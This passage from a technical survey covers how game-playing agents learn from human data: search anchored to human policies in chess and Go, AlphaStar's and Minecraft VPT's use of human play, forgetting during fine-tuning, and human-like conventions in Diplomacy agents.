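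No version of Stockfish or Leela matched more than 46% of human moves at any skill level, while the best Maia result was above 52%. Maia's lowest result, from using the network trained on 1900-rated players to predict the moves of 1100-rated players, was 46%, the same as the best engine result. Between ratings of 1100 and 1900, every Maia network predicted human moves more accurately than every engine. Weakening an engine makes it play worse moves, but these tend to differ from the moves that people of the same strength play.

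Maia uses a network much like AlphaZero's but chooses each move without search. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that adding a tree search of ten passes made the predictions worse.

### The dispute over search

That result is puzzling, because human players do look ahead. Jacob and colleagues tested search again with the same Maia networks, using a search of 50 passes and varying the constant c, which sets how strongly the human policy guides the search. The Maia network supplied both the policy and the estimates of who would win, so both came from human games. The table shows the share of human moves matched and, in the last two rows, the score against the same network playing without search. In those games, both sides picked moves at random in proportion to each move's probability.

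| | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100, moves matched | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500, moves matched | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900, moves matched | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go clone, moves matched | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Maia 1900, score | – | 72% | 80% | 88% | 92% | 94% |
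| Go clone, score | – | 73% | 81% | 88% | 95% | 96% |

Search helped every network at some settings and hurt every network at c = 0.5. The Maia team's negative result is therefore what we would expect if their search gave the human policy too little weight. The two studies also used different numbers of passes, so the weight may not fully explain the result.

The gains are small but well above the standard errors of about 0.1 points. They also appear at several neighbouring settings, so they are unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of c.

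For the stronger chess players and for Go, moving from no search to c = 2 raised both accuracy and playing strength. An 88% score corresponds to a lead of about 350 Elo points. Lowering c further increased wins but reduced accuracy, and by c = 0.5 both networks predicted human moves less accurately than without search. A developer who tuned the search only for wins would therefore choose a lower c than the one that best matches human play.

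Two patterns suggest that the search improves prediction because it supplies planning that the clones lack. The gain grew with the players' ratings, from 0.2 points at 1100 to 1.1 at 1900. It also tended to grow with thinking time. For Maia 1900, the best setting added 0.8 points in games with three minutes per player and 2.2 points in games with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds a move, although the 2.2-point gain is based on few games.

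As the first section's example showed, top-move accuracy can rise while the rest of the distribution becomes less human. Jacob and colleagues checked for this using cross-entropy. For Maia 1900, it fell from 1.440 without search to 1.418 at c = 2, then rose to 1.529 at c = 0.5. In Go, the lowest value with search was 1.359, compared with 1.388 for the clone alone. Moderate search therefore modelled the full range of human moves better than the clone did, while weakly anchored search modelled it worse.

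### Why tree search acts as a KL penalty

The effect of c follows from some algebra by Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. It starts from the search formula in the first section, under which each pass goes to the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where n(a) counts the visits to the move so far and N counts all visits. Suppose there are m legal moves. Let y(a) be each move's share of the visits, with one extra visit added for every move to avoid division by zero:

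y(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (m + N)

Now define λ = c · √N / (m + N). Substituting both into the search formula turns it into

Q(a) + λ · τ(a) / y(a)

This expression is the slope, with respect to y(a), of the objective

Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(τ ‖ y)

Each pass therefore goes to the move whose share it would be most profitable to increase, and the shares move step by step towards the maximum of the objective. At the maximum all the slopes are equal, because otherwise shifting visits from one move to another would still bring a gain. Calling the common slope α and solving for the shares gives

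y(a) = λ · τ(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α chosen so that the shares add up to 1.

This objective is almost the same as the one in the previous section, except that the two policies inside the KL divergence are swapped. The earlier objective was average reward minus λ times a KL divergence from the human anchor. The swap matters little when λ is large but a great deal when λ is small. The table uses the earlier example, in which people choose moves A, B and C with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%, and the moves are worth 0, 0.1 and 0.3.

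| λ | Usual penalty, KL(π ‖ τ) | Tree search's penalty, KL(τ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56%, 31%, 13% | 56%, 31%, 13% |
| 0.1 | 18%, 24%, 59% | 19%, 14%, 67% |
| 0.03 | under 0.1%, 0.4%, 99.6% | 6%, 4%, 90% |

KL(τ ‖ π) is an average over the moves people play, so it becomes very large if the agent almost never plays a common human move. Even at a λ of 0.03, the agent keeps 6% for move A. Its cross-entropy with human moves is 2.64, compared with 6.60 under the usual penalty. Its move-matching accuracy is 10% under both, because C is the most probable move either way. (When Jacob and colleagues extended the method to Diplomacy, they used the penalty in its usual direction.)

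The formula also shows that, for a fixed c, the human policy has less influence in longer searches, because λ is roughly c/√N once the passes far outnumber the legal moves. Jacob and colleagues use c/√N even for their short searches, which makes their λ about 0.29 at c = 2 and 0.07 at c = 0.5. With the 1,600 passes per move that AlphaGo Zero used in self-play, a c of 2 would give a λ of only 0.05, and keeping λ at 0.29 would require a c of about 11. Giving a human-like program more search time without raising c will therefore make it stronger but less human-like.

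The correspondence is approximate, particularly for short searches. Grill and colleagues prove that, if the values stay fixed, no move's share differs from the ideal by more than (m − 1)/(m + N). With 35 legal moves (m), typical for chess, and 50 passes (N), the bound is 40 percentage points, which guarantees very little, but with 1,600 passes it is about two points. A short search can also leave a move with no visits. In the cross-entropy tests, Jacob and colleagues used ideal shares computed from the formula instead of visit counts, because a single human move with no visits would have made the result infinite.

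The best c was 5 for predicting players rated 1100 or 1500 and 2 for players rated 1900. In terms of λ, the stronger players respond to smaller differences in value. Quantal response theory predicts this pattern, which appeared in games the networks had not seen, with one λ for every position. The evidence is indirect because each group of players also had its own clone as the anchor.

### Better predictions from better clones

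Since 2022 most of the improvement in move prediction has come from the clones themselves. *Maia-2* (Tang et al., 2024) replaced the separate Maia networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Predictions from separately trained networks can vary implausibly with rating, for instance from the best move for a 1300 player to a blunder for a 1400 player and back to the best move for a 1500 player. Tang and colleagues therefore tested the predictions for coherence across skill levels as well as accuracy. They also built a test set of games between players of different strengths, which the original Maia test did not cover.

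Allie, introduced in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), models a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model models text, and takes all the moves played so far as input. Monroe and colleagues compare Allie with the Maia models on the same 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

| Model | Parameters | Moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
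| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with adaptive search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a language model not designed for chess, predicted human moves better than Maia-2, possibly because it was given the earlier moves of the game and Maia-2 was not. People follow plans, so their recent moves help to predict the next one. Monroe and colleagues tested the effect of this history directly in Maia-3. Accuracy rose substantially when they gave the network the previous seven positions, but extending the history to 31 brought no substantial further gain.

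Maia-3 and Allie both use move history, so history cannot explain Maia-3's lead. The smallest Maia-3 predicts moves nearly as well as Allie's policy with about a seventieth of the parameters. Monroe and colleagues credit a design that represents each square of the board separately and adapts to the way the pieces move. Maia-3 also had different training data, consisting of blitz games played between January 2023 and July 2025 and sampled so that every skill level counted equally.

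Search added only 0.2 percentage points to Allie's accuracy, with a margin of 0.1 on each figure. A better network may already capture much of what a short search used to add. The earlier gains from search were also smallest in fast games, and this test contains only fast games. Maia-3 made its predictions without search, so its results don't show whether a well-tuned search would improve it. The 54.3% that Jacob and colleagues reached with Maia 1900 can't be compared directly with the figures in the table because it comes from a different set of games and players.

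### How a clone plays badly

A clone that takes a rating as input can play the same position like a beginner or an expert. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside Maia-2, one such clone, when the rating input changes. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating, then switches to the best move as the rating rises and doesn't switch back. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's winning probability by more than ten percentage points.

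They first tested whether the network encodes less information about the position when set to a low rating. For each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, they trained a simple classifier called a linear probe to detect the concept from the network's internal activity. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and a typical probe's accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across the rating levels. So when the network is set to a beginner rating and predicts a move that ignores a threat, its internal activity still contains information about that threat.

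To test whether that information could support better moves, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, which converts the internal activity into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They trained a separate layer for each concept, using the correct moves as targets. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% on positions held out from the retraining, but the layers lost much of their benefit on positions involving other concepts. Maia-2 also solves every position used here when set to a high rating, so the increase does not mean that a small adjustment turns the beginner setting into a strong all-round player.

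Maia-2 was trained to match the moves people play, which does not require it to err for the same reasons. A beginner may lose a queen without noticing the attack on it, while Maia-2 can predict the same losing move even when information about the attack is easy to read from its activations. If a model that imitates people already has the knowledge needed for stronger moves, a little further training to win might quickly remove its human mistakes. Jiao and colleagues did not test this, because they trained on correct moves rather than wins.

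Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off the components of Maia-3 called attention heads one at a time and measured how much each affected the score of a given move. Raising the player rating from 700 to 2500 shifted the average influence towards later layers for every type of move, by up to 0.88 of a layer in a network with eight. Puzzles that require a checkmate in three moves did not produce a larger shift than puzzles with a checkmate in one, which is evidence against the network looking further ahead for stronger players.

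### What top-move accuracy misses

Move-matching accuracy depends little on whether an agent reproduces a player's blunders. Suppose a player has a 10% chance of blundering on each of 40 moves and otherwise makes the obvious choice. An agent that always makes the obvious choice will match 90% of the player's moves without ever blundering, whereas the player blunders about four times a game. As a practice opponent, such an agent would be much too strong for its supposed rating. Chess test sets can make the problem worse by leaving out moves made in time trouble.

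The move-prediction score does not measure timing. People answer a forced recapture at once, think for a long time in a difficult middlegame, and resign when they see no hope. Allie models both thinking time and resignation, but *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports no direct comparison for either because no other chess program was known to model them. An online opponent that takes three seconds over every move may be recognisable as a program even if its moves are human-like.

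Move-prediction accuracy also largely fails to measure an agent's strength over a whole game. At c = 2, search raised Maia 1900's accuracy by about one percentage point and its playing strength by about 350 Elo. Before search was added, Maia 1900 had the best published accuracy for players of its level, yet Jacob and colleagues judged from its Lichess ratings that it was hundreds of Elo points weaker than the people it imitated, except in the very fastest games. They did not test the version with search against people, so any claim that it closes this gap is inferred from its results against the version without search.

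A model given only a player's rating can at best learn what players of that rating do on average. Individuals differ enough that, as Monroe and colleagues recount, earlier researchers could reliably identify players from a few of their games, and could better predict a player's moves by training a clone further on that player's games. An agent can therefore match moves across thousands of players more accurately than any other agent and still not play like any of them.

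## Removing one training signal at a time in StarCraft and Minecraft

Move-prediction accuracy measures how closely a clone follows its data, but not how much those data contribute to a stronger agent built on the clone. Researchers measure that contribution through ablation, in which they retrain the system without one ingredient, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. The agents play whole games, so compounding errors affect their results.

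AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human data, starting from random play, and within a day it overtook the player based on imitating human moves. But a Go player chooses from at most 361 points each turn. The strategy game StarCraft II and the building game Minecraft are much harder to explore by chance, and agents that started without human data learned very little in either.

### How AlphaStar used human games

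In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a player has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and a game takes thousands of actions. They give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it wins less often, so it learns by trial and error to avoid aircraft before it learns to use them well.

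Training began with behavioural cloning on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The researchers then fine-tuned the resulting policy on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200 on MMR, a scale similar to Elo. Fine-tuning raised its win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" bot from 87% to 96%. At this stage, the researchers mainly wanted a varied policy, because all later training would start from it.

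The clone also received a summary of the human player's strategy in each game. The summary listed the first 20 units and buildings in order, along with the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared at any point. The researchers left it blank in 10% of cases so that the clone also learned to play without one. An input like this can help with the problem of mixed styles described earlier, because it indicates which kind of player the clone is copying.

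Reinforcement learning came next, with the game's result as the main reward. Human games still shaped training in two ways. A KL penalty discouraged the agent from departing from the clone. The main agents also drew strategy summaries at random from human games and sometimes earned extra reward for following them. For the opening, this reward depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's build order into the human one.

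The opponents came from a league of current and past agents. To avoid the cycles that ordinary self-play can fall into, each main agent played about a third of its games against the latest agents and most of the rest against past ones, choosing a past opponent B with a probability proportional to

(1 − P(agent beats B))^p

where p is a positive number that controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. With p = 2, for example, an opponent that the agent beats half the time is 25 times as likely to come up as one it beats nine times in ten. The league also contained "exploiters", agents whose job was to find weaknesses in the others. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters to the human clone so that they would look for new weaknesses from a fresh start.

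*TStarBot-X* (2020) describes another StarCraft II league, in which some exploiters started from more specialised clones. The developers made these by fine-tuning a general clone on six sets of human games, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, such as an early attack with worker units.

### What the human data added to AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues ran their ablations in a smaller setting, with one map, one race (the Protoss), no exploiters and at most 10 billion training steps. The table gives each version's Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents. From the third row on, each version adds one component to the version in the row above.

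| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Self-play with no human data | 149 |
| Clone alone, without self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| With a KL penalty towards the clone | 1,400 |
| With human strategy summaries | 1,540 |

On the same scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0, the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot has 418 and the Elite bot has 603. Self-play without human data therefore produced an agent weaker than the Very Easy bot. The test agents had all descended from human clones, which may have favoured the versions that used human data, but an agent rated this low has still not learned much of the game. More training might have helped it, so the result does not prove that human data are indispensable in StarCraft.

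Self-play added only 84 points when the clone was just the starting point, but 604 when training also used the KL penalty and the strategy summaries. Most of the benefit of self-play therefore depended on using the human data throughout training. The researchers added the ingredients in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show what the summaries would have contributed without the penalty.

The choice of opponents mattered less in these tests. Plain self-play reached 1,519, almost as high as the mixture with past opponents, but its agents lost more often to their own earlier versions. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the league raised the main agents from 1,540 to 1,824.

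All these ratings measure strength. The KL penalty could have raised them by keeping useful strategies available for the agent to refine, even if the refined strategies looked nothing like human play. The table supports the claim that human data help an agent explore, but it provides little evidence on whether the strongest version of the agent plays more like a person than the weaker ones.

### AlphaStar against people

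After the full system had trained for 44 days, Vinyals and colleagues tested it on Battle.net, the game's official online service, using anonymous accounts against players who had opted in to the experiment. The clone had played there earlier, so the same agent can be compared directly before and after reinforcement learning.

| Race | Clone's rating (MMR) | Final agent's rating (MMR) |
|---|---|---|
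| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

On average, the clone ranked above 84% of players. The final agent ranked above 99.8% and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with every race. In these games it chose its own strategy, without a human summary to follow.

The clone was rated more than 2,200 points below the winners whose games it had last learned from. Compounding errors are a plausible cause, but the researchers did not test for them separately. A limit on how fast AlphaStar could act does not explain the gap, since it made no difference to the clone's results in games against itself.

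AlphaStar could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It also had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and acted about 110 milliseconds after seeing the game. Depending on the race, it averaged 200 to 259 actions per minute, against 234 to 317 for its human opponents, and its peak rates were much lower. Both tightening and loosening the action limit made the agent weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that an agent allowed more actions may focus on fine control of its units instead of learning varied strategies.

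These restrictions make the contest fairer and rule out some inhuman ways of winning, such as commanding every unit at once, but they don't limit the agent's choice of strategy. The paper's best evidence of how the agent's play seemed to people is a statement by Dario Wünsch, a professional player who advised the team. Wünsch thinks AlphaStar has excellent control but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that it sometimes misses things when several events happen at once. Wünsch co-wrote the paper and knew which player was the program, so a test with independent judges who did not know would be much stronger evidence.

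### Learning Minecraft from unlabelled video

Many Minecraft players post videos of themselves digging, gathering materials and crafting tools. The videos do not show which keys the players pressed, so developers cannot use them directly for behavioural cloning. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found a way to recover the missing actions.

The researchers first paid people to play and recorded their key presses and mouse movements along with the screen. They trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers an action from the video before and after it, on 1,962 hours of these recordings. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next. If a menu opens from one frame to the next, the network can infer that the player pressed the menu key, whatever the player's reason. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly, and they used it to label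 about 70,000 hours of online video.

Later tests suggested that 100 hours of paid play would have been enough. In 2026 *MOBA-VL* applied the same approach to the mobile battle game *Honor of Kings*, using only about 1,000 minutes of recorded human play to train the labelling model.

Baker and colleagues then cloned the labelled videos. The clone could chop down trees, swim and hunt animals, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. The comparison is imperfect because the people in the videos may have been pursuing other goals, but a crafting table is a basic step towards most of the game's tools.

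The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes skilled players more than 20. The agent earned a reward for each item along the way, from logs to iron tools to diamonds. It controlled the game with a virtual mouse and keyboard, acting 20 times a second. To collect a single log, it had to hold down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. An agent that had a 50% chance of attacking at each step would do this about once in a billion billion attempts.

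| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Reward | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Near 0 | Occasional sticks |
| Clone of all the videos | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| The same clone after more cloning on early-game videos | 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
| As in the row above, but without a KL penalty | Stalled after 100,000 games | Crafting tables |

The second agent could mine iron ore and build a furnace, but never learned to smelt the ore. Baker and colleagues think the clone was too unlikely to try smelting, even when it had the materials, for the reward to reinforce it.

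Baker and colleagues added the KL penalty towards the clone to stop the agent from forgetting skills, not to make its play human-like. The clone may have learned something about furnaces from the videos, but early in training it rarely gets far enough to use one. While reinforcement learning improves its tree-chopping, the same updates can erase what it learned about later steps. The penalty protects those skills until the agent gets far enough to be rewarded for using them.

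The best version made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for human players with the same goal. Baker and colleagues call this human-level, which is a fair description of the agent's success rate at these two steps. But people were far better at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe, which they did in 12% of games. About four in five of the people who found diamonds went on to make the pickaxe, while the agent did so in about one in eight of the games where it found diamonds. An agent can therefore match people's overall success at a task but fail at different steps.

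### Which clone makes the best starting point

Besides using the early-game videos, Baker and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the original clone on recordings of paid players who had ten minutes to build a simple house. Before any reinforcement learning, this house-building version made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original clone, while the early-game version made 2.5 times as many and showed no new skills. Yet in preliminary experiments the early-game version was the better starting point for reinforcement learning. This may be because house-building narrowed the agent's behaviour to activities that have little to do with mining, but the comparison does not establish this.

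Prediction error was also a poor guide to how useful a clone would be for further training. Baker and colleagues trained the original clone on the online videos for 30 passes through the data. Its predictions of the paid players' actions began to get worse after seven passes, but later versions kept producing better agents when fine-tuned on the house-building data. A developer who wanted the closest imitation of the paid players might have stopped much earlier. The result concerns a particular group of players and further cloning rather than reinforcement learning.

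### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied the loss of skills more systematically. They divide a task into situations close to the start, which the agent meets constantly, and distant ones that it reaches only after some learning. Practice on the close situations changes the network and can ruin its behaviour in the distant ones. The damage doesn't show at the time because the agent isn't visiting the distant situations.

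This happens even if the clone starts out reasonably competent everywhere. Small early errors keep it from getting far, so at first it trains almost entirely on situations near the start. By the time the agent has corrected those errors, it may have lost the skills it needs next.

The main experiment used NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The starting clone scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse, and it did not recover. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the clone's behavior raised the score to over 10,000.

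The researchers compared two versions of this penalty. Both use the KL divergence from the clone to the agent, the same direction as in tree search. Kickstarting applies the penalty in situations the agent is currently visiting. The other version applies it in a stored sample of situations from the clone's original training. Kickstarting worked best in NetHack, where the clone's training had covered the whole range of play it needed.

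In the platform game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the starting agent had trained only on the seventh room and beyond, but then had to play from the first. Kickstarting failed because it pushed the agent to copy the original network's choices in rooms that network had never seen. The stored sample worked better, and its advantage appeared once the agent reached the seventh room. In a sequence of four simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the stored sample completed all four 80% of the time, while ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. So the situations where a developer applies the penalty can matter as much as its weight λ.

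In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues also compared how deep into the dungeon each agent went and how long it took. The clone's pattern was very different from that of the expert it had copied, but reinforcement learning with kickstarting brought it closer. The KL-regularised choice rule allows for this when a clone is weaker than its source. However, the expert was a rule-based program called AutoAscend. Such programs pursue a high score more consistently than many people do, so reinforcement learning might not bring a clone of human players closer to the people it copied in the same way.

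When agents trained without a penalty relearned a lost skill, their new policies differed significantly from the original ones. Wołczyk and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had found new solutions instead of recovering the old ones. An agent that starts from human play and later wins at the same task may therefore have learned little of its final technique from people.

### Video-game agents in 2026

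Several recent agents start from a vision-language model, a network that already handles images and text, and learn to play many games. In November 2026, a team at miHoYo, the Chinese maker of *Genshin Impact*, published a paper on one called Gamer. Sada (2026), in *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games*, reports that Gamer receives five screen images a second, has no access to the game's internal data, and responds with keyboard and mouse commands.

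*miHoYo、ゲームを遊ぶAIの研究成果を公開。AIがゲーム画面を見てキーボード＆マウスを操作* (松本, 2026) describes how miHoYo trained Gamer. The team started with Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and trained it to imitate the controls in tens of thousands of hours of recorded play. They then added explanations of what each action was for, to teach the model to act towards a goal. Finally, Gamer played for itself and learned by trial and error which actions achieved its goals. The sequence is close to the one Baker and colleagues used in Minecraft, with written goals in place of early-game videos.

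After the final training stage, reinforcement learning, the team tested Gamer on parts of the role-playing game *Honkai: Star Rail* that had been left out of training. Gamer completed 80.0% of the intermediate goals in one side quest and 83.6% in another. Its average success rate on seven minigames was 49.7%, compared with 17.1% for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.1 Sol. Measuring what reinforcement learning added would require scores for the cloned version on the same quests and minigames.

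miHoYo's researchers had also contributed to a separate family of models, GameScaling, a month earlier. According to TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse* (2026), the developers built these by continuing the pretraining of another Qwen model. In *NitroGen*, an agent cloned from many games, earlier cloning raised the success rate on unfamiliar games by up to 52% over training from scratch. That is further evidence that human play gives an agent a useful start, this time in games it has not seen before.

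Sada describes Gamer as emulating "human-like behavior" because it looks at the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, but this does not guarantee that it makes decisions as a human would. An agent could take an odd route through every quest, or try each option in a puzzle in order, and still earn the same success rates. This may not matter for the use that miHoYo's team proposes, which is checking automatically that quests still work after an update. Unusual behaviour could even expose faults that ordinary players would miss.

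## Diplomacy, tested on human records and against human players

Researchers used human data mainly to make AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent stronger, and gathered little evidence on whether the agents' play stayed human-like. Diplomacy has been a better test of this, because researchers have compared closely related agents on recorded human games and in games against people. Players also need each other's help to win, so an agent that drifts from human conventions should lose points.

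### How the game works without talk

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units. The first to hold 18 centres wins.

On each turn, every player secretly writes an order for each of their units, and then all orders are revealed at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Support strengthens the other unit's attack or defence, but only if it matches that unit's order exactly. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with many units often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders.

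In the no-press version of Diplomacy, players can't send messages, so they communicate through their orders. For example, a player can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit, or propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*).

When two players want to attack a third, one must attack while the other supports, and either arrangement may work equally well. If each expects the other to attack, neither does. An agent that has learned one arrangement will keep failing among players who use the other. The two-convention game described earlier has the same problem, but in Diplomacy it recurs in thousands of positions, and each player's partner is also a rival.

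When a game ends in a draw, as many do, the studies below score each player by the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Four survivors with 12, 10, 6 and 6 centres would score 46%, 32%, 11% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

### Self-play from a cloned start

Paquette and colleagues collected 156,468 human games and trained a network called DipNet to imitate the players. They then trained a copy further by self-play, with one network playing all seven countries. Half of the reward came from gaining and losing supply centres during the game, and half from the final result.

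Self-play did not make the agent stronger overall. Its TrueSkill rating was 27.4 and the clone's was 28.1, which is not a significant difference. (TrueSkill is similar to Elo but can handle more than two players.) But the agent's cooperation changed. Paquette and colleagues counted how often players supported someone else's unit, and how often that support was effective, meaning the attack or defence would have failed without it. The last column of the table shows the product of the two rates.

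| Players | Share of supports given to other players | Share of those that were effective | Effective help to others, as a share of all supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no-press games | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Copies of the clone | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Copies of the self-play agent | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.5% |

After self-play, the agents offered each other more support, but less of it was useful. Paquette and colleagues conclude that the clone had learned to coordinate support but lost some of that ability during self-play. They note that simple reinforcement-learning methods also fail to learn cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other.

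The evidence that self-play made the agent less human-like is more mixed. The self-play agent's support for others was effective 5.3% of the time, which is about as far below the human figure as the clone's 10.2% is above it. The clone's figure may be too high because most of its training data came from games with messages, in which 23.6% of people's support for others was effective. But on the combined measure in the last column, the self-play agent is further from people than the clone is.

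*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) describes a more successful attempt at reinforcement learning. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, it used a modified form of fictitious play, partly to reduce drift from human conventions. In fictitious play, an agent learns to respond to the policies its opponents have used so far. The resulting agent beat agents trained only by imitation but was weaker than agents that used search.

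### DORA, trained without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. On each turn, one network proposes a shortlist of actions (complete sets of orders) for every player. The agent then searches one turn ahead and computes an approximate equilibrium among the shortlisted actions, using a second network to estimate the final scores. The networks and the search improve each other in a loop, much as in AlphaZero.

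Good actions can be hard to find by chance. In one position, France was winning unless Austria played one of two actions, and random sampling would pick one of them about once in a million attempts. DORA therefore looked for better actions by taking ones that already seemed good and changing the orders of a few neighbouring units.

The researchers first trained DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria, in which the players' interests are strictly opposed. It played 26 games against top human players, winning all 13 as Austria and scoring 73% as France, the much harder side. In theory, self-play should do well in such a game, but DORA had not reached a true equilibrium, since an opponent trained to exploit it won 90.5% of their games.

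In seven-player games, DORA's results depended on who else was playing. The researchers tested it with SearchBot, an earlier agent that also looks one turn ahead but uses networks trained on human games. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, somewhat below the 14.3% expected if all seven players were equally strong, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. A version of SearchBot with DORA's network design scored 0.5%, so SearchBot's older design does not explain its low score.

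These results might simply mean that DORA was the better player, even though its score did not reflect this when it played alone against SearchBots. A comparison between two DORAs, trained in the same way from different random starting points, is more informative. If only skill mattered, a single copy of one playing against six copies of the other should score about 14.3%, but the actual scores were 7.5% and 3.2%. Bakhtin and colleagues infer that each training run produced its own way of coordinating, which did not work with agents from other runs.

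### A human start without an anchor

In the same study, the researchers started self-play from networks trained on human games. The best version, HumanDNVI-NPU, used the original human-trained network to propose actions throughout its training, which the researchers stopped early. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but 3.2% among six DORAs. Starting from human play had led it to conventions that worked much better with human-like agents such as SearchBot than with DORA.

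Still, neither agent played much like people. Jacob and colleagues measured how often each agent's moves matched those in recorded no-press games, counting each unit's order separately. DORA matched 29.1% of orders and HumanDNVI-NPU 37.8%, both low compared with a clone. As a rough comparison, Paquette and colleagues' older clone, tested on a different set of games, matched 61.3% of orders when it could see the human's orders for the preceding units and 47.5% when it had to rely on its own predictions for them.

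HumanDNVI-NPU therefore scored very well against human-like agents while predicting human orders badly.

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues used about 630 held-out games to track the drift during training. One agent they compared, DNVI, starts from the clone, and training can change all its networks. Its predictions of human orders became less accurate as training went on.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives evidence of similar drift outside board games. It compares simulated drivers trained by self-play with and without a penalty for diverging from a model trained to imitate human drivers. The penalised drivers stayed close to that model, as measured by KL divergence, while the unpenalised ones moved steadily away. Driving performance alone would not have revealed this difference, because both groups learned to drive effectively.

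### Search with a human anchor

Ordinary tree search does not work when players move simultaneously, so Jacob and colleagues developed a different method, piKL-hedge. It adapts hedge, an algorithm that looks for an equilibrium by having simulated players repeatedly adjust to one another. Each simulated player pursues the penalised objective set out earlier, its average score minus λ times the KL divergence of its policy from the human clone τ. Before choosing its orders, the agent runs the following procedure for all seven players:

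1. The clone lists up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. Each simulated player starts with equal probabilities for its listed actions, then draws one at random.
3. For each of its actions, the player calculates the score it would have received against the actions the others drew. A value network trained on human games supplies the score. The player keeps a running average, Q(a), for each action.
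4. The player updates its policy and draws a new action.
5. The players repeat steps 3 and 4 for 512 rounds. The final policy is the average over all rounds.

The update in step 4 makes the probability of each action proportional to

exp( (Q(a) + λ · log τ(a)) / (κ + λ) )

where κ is a temperature that falls as the rounds go on. In the early rounds, a high κ keeps the probabilities fairly even, so a few unlucky draws do not rule out a good action. As κ approaches zero, the expression becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the choice rule derived earlier. With λ at zero, the method is ordinary hedge.

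In the earlier example, people choose moves A, B and C 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With λ at 0.1 and κ at 0.3, the update gives 29%, 31% and 39%. As κ falls to zero, the probabilities become 18%, 24% and 59%, as in the earlier table. In Diplomacy, the values Q(a) change each round because the other players are adjusting too.

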